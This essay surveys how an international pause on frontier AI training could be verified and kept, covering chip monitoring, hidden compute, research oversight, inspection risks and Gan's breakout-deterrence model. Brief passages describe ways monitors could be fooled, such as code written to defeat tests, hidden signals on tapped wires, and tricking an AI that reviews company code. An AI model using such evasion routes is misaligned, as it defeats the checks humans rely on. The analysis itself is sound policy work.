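The tools for checking what datacentres compute are still not ready for use. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting datacentres down. Inspectors and satellites could check a shutdown fairly well, because a datacentre can't train models without power. With working verification tools, datacentres could run again for customers or permitted research while the limit on training stayed in place.

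According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's monitoring equipment would take one to two years to develop. If work began when the plan was published in July 2026, the equipment would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest. A treaty that took effect sooner would therefore have to be much blunter, and more expensive for both economies, than one signed in 2028.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers produced their models as they claimed and that the models have the required properties. They must also account for all the computing at known datacentres and make sure there are no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and proposed six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do all four tasks by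 itself.

| Layer | How it works | New hardware | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Secure chips, which may have to replace existing ones | A supplier could build in a secret way around them |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Add-on devices, and redesigned equipment for the strongest versions | Nobody has solved all the technical and security problems |
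| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and other signals, and inspectors rerun samples of the work | Sensors and a small trusted cluster | Code could be written to fool the tests |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | None | A small, loyal team may keep the secret |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | None | Some people lie well |
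| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | None | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The last three layers need little preparation. The first three would be more exact, but a determined state could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors could add some versions of the taps and sensors to chips already in use, while built-in security features might require a country to replace chips worth many billions of dollars.

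Six imperfect layers of verification can be strong together. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it only one time in 64. In practice, the failures would often have a common cause. For example, a project with only a few dozen trusted staff would be less likely to produce a whistleblower and also harder to spy on.

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for rules about thousands of chips running for months. This scope protects the privacy of small users, but it leaves out many of the experiments that a ban on research would have to cover.

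### How much could stay hidden

Plan A estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a cheating country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from the other 1.5%.

Smuggling suggests that 98.5% is optimistic. Of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, 1.5% is about 257,000. Epoch AI documented more than that, nearly 300,000, as diverted or missing, and its median estimate of 660,000 is 3.9% of the world total. China could declare the smuggled chips, and inspectors might find any it didn't declare, because they would have access that American customs officials lack. But if China wanted to cheat, the obvious chips to hide would be those missing from American records.

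The figure also depends on whose chips the percentage refers to. *Additional research for Plan A*, a forum post with discussion, includes a more precise statement from the plan's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. If China has 12% of the world's compute, the upper end is nearly an eighth of its own supply. The United States could then have located 98.5% of the world's chips but only 88% of China's.

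Suppose the world has 10 million chips and a country hides 150,000 of them, or 1.5%. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the hidden chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 193 days. A run of that size produced Agent-0, an early model in *AI 2027*, and would be a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft.

So the decade comes mostly from the many experiments that lead to a better model and from the chips needed to run AI researchers, not from the time needed for one training run. In Plan A's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029 and uses about half of them for research, while the secret project has about 500,000. Superintelligence is about a year away when the countries agree. The question is how long the secret project would take to do that year of work with one two-hundredth of the research chips.

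If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, it would take 200 years. But research also depends on people and ideas, so speed probably rises more slowly than compute. The table shows what happens if speed rises with the square root of compute, so that doubling it takes four times as many chips, or with the cube root, so that doubling it takes eight times as many. These assumptions are illustrative, and the true relationship could lie outside them.

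| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | One run of 10²⁷ FLOP | A year of research, square root | A year of research, cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 58 days | 14 years | 6 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 days | 8 years | 4 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 10 days | 6 years | 3 years |

The middle row uses the supplement's median estimate of what China could hide, without adjusting for the chance that the United States later finds the project. Only the smallest project takes more than a decade, and only under the square-root assumption. The comparison may still be too reassuring, because it assumes that reaching superintelligence would have taken all the world's research chips. A single company might have done it with a fraction of them.

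The decade estimate makes other assumptions that could fail:

- The hidden supply stays small. A secret factory, or a steady leak of new chips from a declared one, would shorten the time.
- The project has to make most of its own discoveries. Plan A slows the development of new algorithms for this reason, but it also makes research public, which would help a secret project.
- Nobody steals the weights of a better model to run on the hidden chips.
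- The agreement starts early enough. A participant who defends the plan in *Additional research for Plan A* considers covert projects much more worrying if AI has already automated most AI research by then.

In the post, the AI Futures Project acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" and says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects. A decade is plausible for a small project that starts early and learns little from outside, but governments should not count on having that long.

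Ordinary computers are a smaller worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest decentralised training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, even with specialised AI chips. No government could secretly recruit enough consumer devices to train one frontier model, which Plan A estimates would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

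### Checking research

Research is harder to check than training because many experiments need very little compute. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the new methods behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP in total, which eight H100s can perform in under four days. MIRI's draft would let anyone own 16 H100s without monitoring, so a ban on such research could not rely on monitoring chips.

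Many ideas succeed in small experiments but fail in large models, and testing them in large models usually takes far more compute. One participant in the forum discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. That could be true even if half of all methods come from small experiments, provided the methods that need large experiments bring most of the improvement.

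A team might secretly discover a better training method on a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to exploit it, which would give inspectors a second chance to catch the violation. Inspectors, or software they trusted, could examine the code for every large run and look for methods that were not known when the agreement began. Scher considers these checks one of the most useful of 28 possible mechanisms. They would not stop a country from using the new method in a secret datacentre, which he regards as the hardest problem.

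Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are the most promising ways to find secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more in a country where exposing a state project could lead to prison. The treaty could let countries demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but no country has ever demanded one under that convention, perhaps because doing so is itself a serious accusation.

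Known AI companies would be easier to monitor. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could review the companies' code and report only suspected violations, which would protect other secrets. But inspectors would have to make sure that the review covered all the code and that nobody had tricked the reviewing AI.

The number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers can advance frontier AI. He guesses that making the research a crime would reduce total effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. The researchers who continued might be those backed by a government.

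AI systems that can do research could undermine much of this. A secret project that used them instead of people would have fewer employees who might talk, and it could add researchers by copying files. Inspectors could require chips to run only approved models, but the restriction would have to withstand owners determined to defeat it. Scher compares it to the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record. The restriction also wouldn't cover undeclared chips. A ban on research would therefore be easier to enforce if it began before AI could do most of the research.

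Plan A's rule that companies publish their training methods would also make an agreement easier to enforce, according to 80,000 Hours, but it would reveal nothing about undeclared sites. Searching for those sites would require powers that any government could also use against critics or legitimate scientists.

### Why proof of compliance can be dangerous

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, explains why better inspection can make an agreement less acceptable. Each side needs to see that the other is complying, but the openness this requires can also show a rival where and how to attack. If proving compliance takes more openness than a country can safely allow, there will be no agreement, even if both would gain from one.

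Suppose the United States would gain 20 units of value from an agreement and lose 100 from a crippling attack on its datacentres. The United States can then accept inspections that raise the chance of such an attack by up to 20 percentage points. If China will sign only with access that raises the chance by 25 points, the two countries cannot agree. A tool that gave China the same confidence but raised the chance by only 10 points would make an agreement possible.

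Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the arms competition between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had reason to worry about inspections. The United States and Britain bombed it in December 1998, and in 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

The same problem is acute at a hardened datacentre. Foreign inspectors would see the layout, cooling and power supply, which would help their government plan sabotage or a missile strike. They would also meet staff whom their intelligence service might recruit. Network taps could be more dangerous than inspectors, because they would put partly foreign equipment on the wires that the air gap protects. Even a register of chip locations would be useful as a list of targets.

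By signing a treaty that allows inspections, a country would give up some of the protection from sabotage it had spent heavily on. If it refused access, its rival would have to rely on satellites and spies, and would remain suspicious. The order of events matters because, if both countries harden their datacentres before they negotiate, inspectors will be asking for access to sites designed to keep foreigners out.

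Revealing where datacentres are is less dangerous than revealing where some weapons are. A country could lose its ability to retaliate if a rival knew the location of its nuclear submarines, but it would still have its nuclear weapons if it lost its datacentres. This difference will shrink if armies come to depend on AI for defence. For now, the theft of model weights may be a greater concern than a military strike, because the thief could use the model and the owner might never find out.

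### Inspecting without seeing everything

Most proposed solutions try to tell inspectors whether an owner is complying without revealing the underlying information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to do this for data entering and leaving a datacentre. A tap on every outside wire turns the data into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the data. Inspectors keep only the hashes, which reveal practically nothing about the contents. They can later select some hashes and require the owner to send the original data to a secure facility. Machines there check whether the data match the hashes and comply with the rules, and the inspectors learn only the result.

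This would make it hard to run a secret job and send the results out over the tapped wires. A cheater might still hide a message in the electrical signal, so the design includes a gateway device to remove such messages. The design would not detect results carried out on a storage device or sent over a wire that the inspectors had missed. The secure facility would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would hold sensitive data from many sites.

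Some Nvidia chips already have Confidential Computing, a feature that could let two countries run a program they had both approved without either seeing the other's data. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a powerful state. China would also have to trust that an American company had not left a backdoor for the US government, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei and the Chinese government.

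Jointly built devices could reduce that suspicion. Engineers from both countries would agree on an open design, make more devices than they needed and choose some at random to take apart. If one side had secretly altered 20 out of 100, dismantling ten would find at least one altered device about 90% of the time, but if it had altered only one, the chance would be 10%. Random checks are better at detecting widespread cheating than a single altered device, which might be enough to steal a model if it were in the right place.

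The third idea is to analyse the data at a neutral site. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters guarded by both countries, so that neither could enter or change the equipment alone. These would be much easier to protect than a full datacentre, but datacentre owners would still have to send code and data to them. A site in a third country would depend on that country's ability to resist pressure from both the US and China. A jointly guarded site could stop working as soon as either country withdrew its guards, so the agreement would need rules for that case.

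Researchers from the two countries have begun to work on these problems together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) discusses ways to develop tools that both governments could trust. It divides the methods into oversight, technical proof and monitoring of infrastructure, and notes that some are much more mature than others. The governments could start by testing these methods at an ordinary datacentre with no valuable secrets, where each side could try to cheat or spy without putting a frontier model at risk.

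## How much time a pause allows, alone and under an agreement

Verification tools that both governments trust do not exist yet, so a company or country that slows down now does so alone. How long it can do this without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead and how fast a rival could close it. Under an agreement both sides would stop, but each would still need enough time to respond if the other secretly started again.

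### Slowing down alone

As a small-scale example, Anthropic has delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if necessary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company will also wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

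The six-week delay will probably gain very little time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project estimated it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The gain is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so they can start the next training run with better methods and make up most of the lost weeks.

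Waiting periods would do more, because they slow the use of AI to build better AI. If Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration, Lifland expects full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that starts with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months.

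Amodei wants more time than that. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects (a passage discussed in Bauschard's *The Race to What?*, 2026). In a second essay in November, he put the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months (quoted by StanislavKrym). By his figures, American companies could usually gain a year at most, the low end of what he wants, and would then have no lead left.

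Amodei's answer is to slow China down too. His September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access to foreign datacentres. It also proposed putting independent evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, and then coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) kept both the export controls and the coordination with China. He called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

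The two halves of this plan conflict. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". A Chinese technology commentator complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. The foreign ministry dismissed the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, think China's position could change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

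Bauschard doubts that a small lead in models would let either country dominate the other, since military power also needs factories, energy, minerals and trained people. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer than its lead. Lifland also disagrees with Amodei, but because he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China raced anyway, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

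### How long a leader can stop

A follower six months behind may need longer than six months to catch up with a leader that stops, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a leading and a following country, works out how much longer. In the model, compute grows at a steady rate:

K(t) = K₀e^(gt)

K(t) is the amount of compute after t months, K₀ is the starting amount and g is the monthly growth rate. Gan sets g so that compute doubles every six months.

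The leader's capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. It rises at this rate:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute that the leader uses to make its models more capable. φ(F) is the productivity of research aided by AI at level F, and Gan assumes it rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1. The exponent ε is 0.5, so four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. At full speed, with half its compute going to research, the leader gets from F = 0 to F = 1 in 18 months.

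The follower's capability, B, rises in two ways:

dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ(F − B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a, measured at capability 0, and research capacity grows at rate γ, which Gan sets so that capacity doubles every year. The second term is what the follower learns from the leader. This closes a fraction δ (about 10.6%) of the gap each month and falls to zero if the follower gets ahead.

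A simpler version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows why catching up takes so long. If the gap is G when the leader stops, the follower needs (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months to close it, where δ is the rate at which it closes the gap by learning from the leader and a is its monthly gain from its own research. Suppose the gap is 100 points and the follower gains 16.7 points a month, about 13.3 from learning and 3.4 from its own research. That is enough to stay six months behind a moving leader. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks, so the follower has less to learn each month. It closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31.

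Gan took two of the model's inputs, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, from the AI Futures Project, then calculated that learning from the leader must account for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured this share. Without that learning, the follower would catch up in six months.

A leader could also slow down without stopping. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed, so the leader could cut research from 50% of its compute to just under 1% and still finish first. But its lead would almost disappear, and the follower's AI would become the main source of danger. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 72% in this case, compared with 80% if both countries race.

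Pausing to do safety research works much better in the model. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the chance of catastrophe falls to 29%. If both countries pause, the chance is 27% after 12 months and 7% after 24. These figures assume that whoever finishes first also ends the danger from the other country's AI. Without that assumption, the chance after a joint 24-month pause is 79%, because the follower resumes having done less safety research and completes its own risky project.

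### Paying to deter a breakout

Under an agreement neither country falls behind, but each could gain by breaking out in secret. Gan gives these illustrative payoffs to each country:

| Outcome | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the agreement needs monitoring. Let m be the rate at which monitors would detect a breakout. If m is 0.05 per month, detection would take 20 months on average. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m.

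If the rival has w months to respond, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that is caught ends up in a race and gets a payoff of 1.0, while one that escapes detection gets 3.2. Breaking out stops being attractive when m is at least ln(2.2/1.5)/w, or 0.383/w, where 2.2 is the gain over racing from a successful breakout and 1.5 is the gain from a joint pause.

Neither country will accept a monitoring burden greater than that 1.5, because it would then do better to race. This limits m to 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window, w, is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

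At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, so deterrence uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing, leaving a gain of 0.64. This gives only a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a cautious government might want better odds. Devoting the whole 1.5 to deterrence would raise the chance to only 49%.

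Deterrence also depends on the threat to resume racing. The threat is believable with these payoffs, since a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by continuing to wait. Even then, an agreement is possible but not certain, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

### How growing compute shortens the window

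Both countries keep adding chips during Gan's pause. After 24 months each has 16 times as much compute, which makes the follower's own research four times as fast if it restarts. What it can learn from the leader has not changed, so the time it needs to catch up falls by only about half.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of deterrence to each country | What remains of the 1.5 gain |
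|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the burden of deterrence outweighs the agreement's value, even though neither country has cheated and the gap in capability is as wide as before. A treaty that required inspectors to find violations within a year would fail even sooner. If the follower broke out at month 12 and inspectors discovered it ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before the discovery.

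Other terms and costs move the date considerably:

| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do matched safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |

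In the second case, the follower does as much safety research as the leader and lets the leader verify it. Gan assumes this cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. If monitoring costs half as much, a follower that starts cheating at month 31.8 or later cannot overtake the leader before the planned 36-month pause ends and the leader restarts, so the agreement does not fail at that point. If monitoring costs twice as much, even the initial 12-month window is too short.

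### When the rivals are closer

An agreement is harder to keep between near equals, because a follower that does most of its own research closes the gap faster. Gan keeps the lag at six months in each of these cases but makes the follower's own research stronger.

| Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
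|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 6.0 | Never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 4.4 | Never |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement between these rivals could begin, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

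Where China belongs in this table depends on how it would cheat. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. If both used compute equally well, China's own research would run at about 0.37 times the American speed, and the agreement would last between 2.5 and 8 months. But a breakout that used all of China's declared datacentres would be hard to hide. Plan A's supplement estimates that China could secretly divert compute equal to up to about 2% of the American total. That is close to Gan's main example, in which the follower's research is worth 1.7% of the leader's compute.

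If the rivals are equal in capability, a country that breaks out of the agreement takes the lead immediately, so how long the agreement can last depends on how large a lead would be decisive. In the model, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead is decisive. If a country needs a 12-month lead, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

### How much the dates depend on Gan's choices

Gan presents the dates as consequences of chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. No evidence establishes how much each government values survival or control over the other, or what monitoring would cost. Gan also assumes that a follower has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that window shrank as compute grew, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

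The result is especially sensitive to the chance of catastrophe. The game sets it at 40% if both countries race and 10% if both pause, but the rest of Gan's model gives 80% for a race. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is only 28%, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement ends almost immediately.

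Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the model's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the highest level of capability first. Being overtaken would therefore be a defeat only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example in a cyberattack. The model's monitoring cost also covers only resources, not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in.

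The finding that the window shrinks is more reliable than the dates. The window shrinks in every case Gan tests that starts with one, and a takeoff twice as slow moves the final date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

### Plan A and the record of past treaties

Plan A would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any agreement in Gan's examples. In its scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold between 2033 and 2040. This is roughly one doubling a year, half Gan's rate. Plan A also lets both countries reach the same capability ceiling, so the case of equal rivals fits it best. If a 12-month lead is decisive, Gan's formula then gives an agreement lasting about 22 months, or about 48 if monitoring costs half as much. Either way, the agreement would end before the five years were up. It could last longer if Plan A's "continue" messages worked as intended, but they would not stop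 a hidden datacentre.

Politics could also end the agreement early. Plan A's writers estimate roughly a 48% chance that it would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman. If the risk is the same every year, it is about 6% a year, or 28% over the five-year pause. At that rate, an agreement signed in 2029 would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact until 2040. The writers individually gave Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening at all.

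Past arms-control agreements have mostly lasted longer than this estimate implies:

| Agreement | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violations |
| New START | 2011–2026 | It expired |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew |

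New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, was to last ten years, with an option to extend it by five, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The two countries extended it, and it expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump had declined to take up a Russian proposal on what should follow, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). The treaty on conventional forces in Europe had already ended in 2023, according to RAND's *New START’s Expiration Will Make the World Less Safe* (2026).

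Russia suspended New START in 2023, before the treaty expired, because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its facilities, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia*. Astral Codex Ten attributes the suspension to tensions over Ukraine, which had little to do with the weapons. The United States could tolerate the suspension for three years because nuclear arsenals change slowly and satellites can still count missile silos. In Gan's main example, a follower in the AI race needs only a third of that time to catch up.

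The Iran deal took effect in January 2016, and Trump withdrew the United States from it a little over two years later, in May 2018. Inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, so good verification did not protect the deal from a change of president. A five-year AI pause would span at least one American presidential election, and Plan A's full eleven years would span at least two.

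### Would a cap on chips stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the window shrinks only because the follower's research capacity keeps growing. If both countries stopped adding chips on the day they stopped training, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, by a rough calculation from the model's equation, however long the pause had lasted. This is longer than the original 12 months because the secret project would gain no chips during the breakout either. Monitoring would never become more expensive, so the agreement could last as long as both governments wanted.

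Slower growth would also let the agreement last longer. It can hold until month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months, and until month 18.9 if compute doubles every six months. The same rough calculation gives about month 34 if compute doubles every year. Governments that wanted more chips for medicine or safety research could therefore allow some growth and accept a shorter agreement.

A cap on chips would do much less if algorithms kept improving. MIRI's draft treaty cites a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms. If that gain helped a secret project as much as extra chips would, it would be like doubling the project's compute every seven or eight months, close to the rate in Gan's main example. Forethought's proposal caps chips but lets algorithms improve slowly, so it would only delay the problem. To remove it, the two countries would also have to restrict research.

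The cap on chips would have to start when the pause does. If the two countries kept adding chips for the first year of the pause, the follower's research capacity would double, and the window would be fixed at about 10 months instead of 15.

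## What each government would gain and lose by signing

Even if a treaty could last for years, each government will sign only if it prefers the terms to what it expects from racing. Each will judge this using its own estimates of the danger and of its chances of winning. A shared fear of catastrophe may not be enough, because the two governments must also agree on who ends up ahead.

### Dividing the gains

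The earlier example assumed evenly matched rivals. Suppose instead that the United States has an 80% chance of winning any race that doesn't end in catastrophe. Winning is still worth 100 to a country, losing 0 and catastrophe −100. A treaty would remove the risk of catastrophe and divide 100 units of wealth and influence between the two countries. Each country should accept any share larger than the payoff it expects from racing.

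| Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Least the United States would accept | Least China would accept if it expects a 20% chance of winning | Least China would accept if it expects a 50% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | 14 | 42.5 |
| 20% | 44 | Any share | 20 |
| 40% | 8 | Any share | Any share |

When the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a treaty is possible if both sides agree about China's chances of winning. In that case, a freeze that preserved the American lead would give the United States 80 of the 100 units and leave both countries better off than racing. But if Chinese leaders think they are catching up and give themselves an even chance, the two countries' demands add up to 113.5 units, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. When the risk is 40%, almost any division is better than racing. Agreeing on terms is therefore hardest when leaders think catastrophe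 is unlikely.

Friedman thinks this bargaining problem is the main flaw in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would give China access to American algorithms and give Chinese companies time to catch up. Those terms might persuade Beijing to sign, though they are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. But Beijing would see a treaty that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections can't solve this problem, because they only show whether a country is keeping terms it has already accepted.

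Most of the limits that researchers have proposed would give at least one government a reason to refuse.

| Term | Likely American objection | Likely Chinese objection |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on training better models | China gets time to catch up in chips | American models stay months ahead |
| Cap on the number of chips | The United States can no longer extend its biggest advantage | The United States keeps about seven times as much compute |
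| Published research | China gets American methods for nothing | Rivals learn about work with military uses |
| Foreign inspectors | Private companies could lose trade secrets | Outsiders see projects that the Communist Party wants to control |
| No publication of frontier weights | Little, since the leading companies keep theirs private | Chinese companies lose an important way to win users abroad |

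Plan A's FAQ, as Friedman describes it, predicts that Chinese leaders will take superintelligence more seriously once the stakes become clear. In the worked example, both governments would then move from the top row to the bottom one, where the terms hardly matter. Friedman replies that Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer less capable AI under their own control. He may be right if they consider the danger moderate. But this preference becomes harder to defend as the danger grows, because having less capable AI under its own control would not protect China from an accident in an American laboratory.

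Plan A would leave the United States with far more compute than China, a point Friedman does not mention. That advantage might make American leaders more willing to share algorithms, but it would also give Beijing a reason not to sign.

Governments could offer benefits unrelated to AI in exchange for concessions. In May 2026 China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Purchases like these could close a small gap between the two sides' demands, but they would not be enough if leaders believed that the winner of the AI race would dominate the loser.

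### China's interests

Xi (2026) gave China's most prominent public statement on AI in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for measures to "forestall loss of control", but he did not propose slowing down. He also objected to "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's phrase for American technology restrictions, and said AI should not be a "solo performance by a single country".

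In the DigiChina forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the remark about loss of control as Xi's first known reference to this risk from AI specifically. She warned against reading too much into it, because "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. Someone could use the same words because they want the Party to control what chatbots tell people or because they fear that a superintelligent system might escape.

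Some Chinese scholars clearly have the second danger in mind. Xue Lan, a professor of AI governance at Tsinghua University, told the Party newspaper People's Daily that loss of control is the most worrying risk, in an interview that Pekingnology (2026) published in English. He said the world must avoid AI that improves itself without human engineers, which is almost the same red line as Hendrycks and Khoja's "intelligence recursion". But when the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue described the danger again and did not say yes or no.

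Xue also agreed that China fears falling behind, because earlier industrial revolutions began in Europe and the United States and reached China late. American restrictions have strengthened China's wish for self-reliance, according to a report carried by Fortune (2026). Friedman adds that the Party considers technological independence essential to its own security, the economy and the armed forces. Beijing would therefore be reluctant to sign a treaty that made Chinese AI depend on American chips or shared laboratories, even if the treaty made China richer.

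Party control is another obstacle. China's government can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but Friedman thinks it is poorly suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure of work linked to the military. Inspectors who could report violations to a foreign government would check the Party in a way no domestic institution does. But a treaty would also give Chinese officials a reason to supervise their own AI companies more closely, which they might welcome.

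China also presents AI as a matter of development rights. Xi warned that unequal access could create a "new historical injustice" and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. The day before his speech, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who also contributed to the DigiChina forum, sees open models as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. If a treaty stopped China from publishing frontier weights, it would have to explain to these partners why they could no longer have the best Chinese models.

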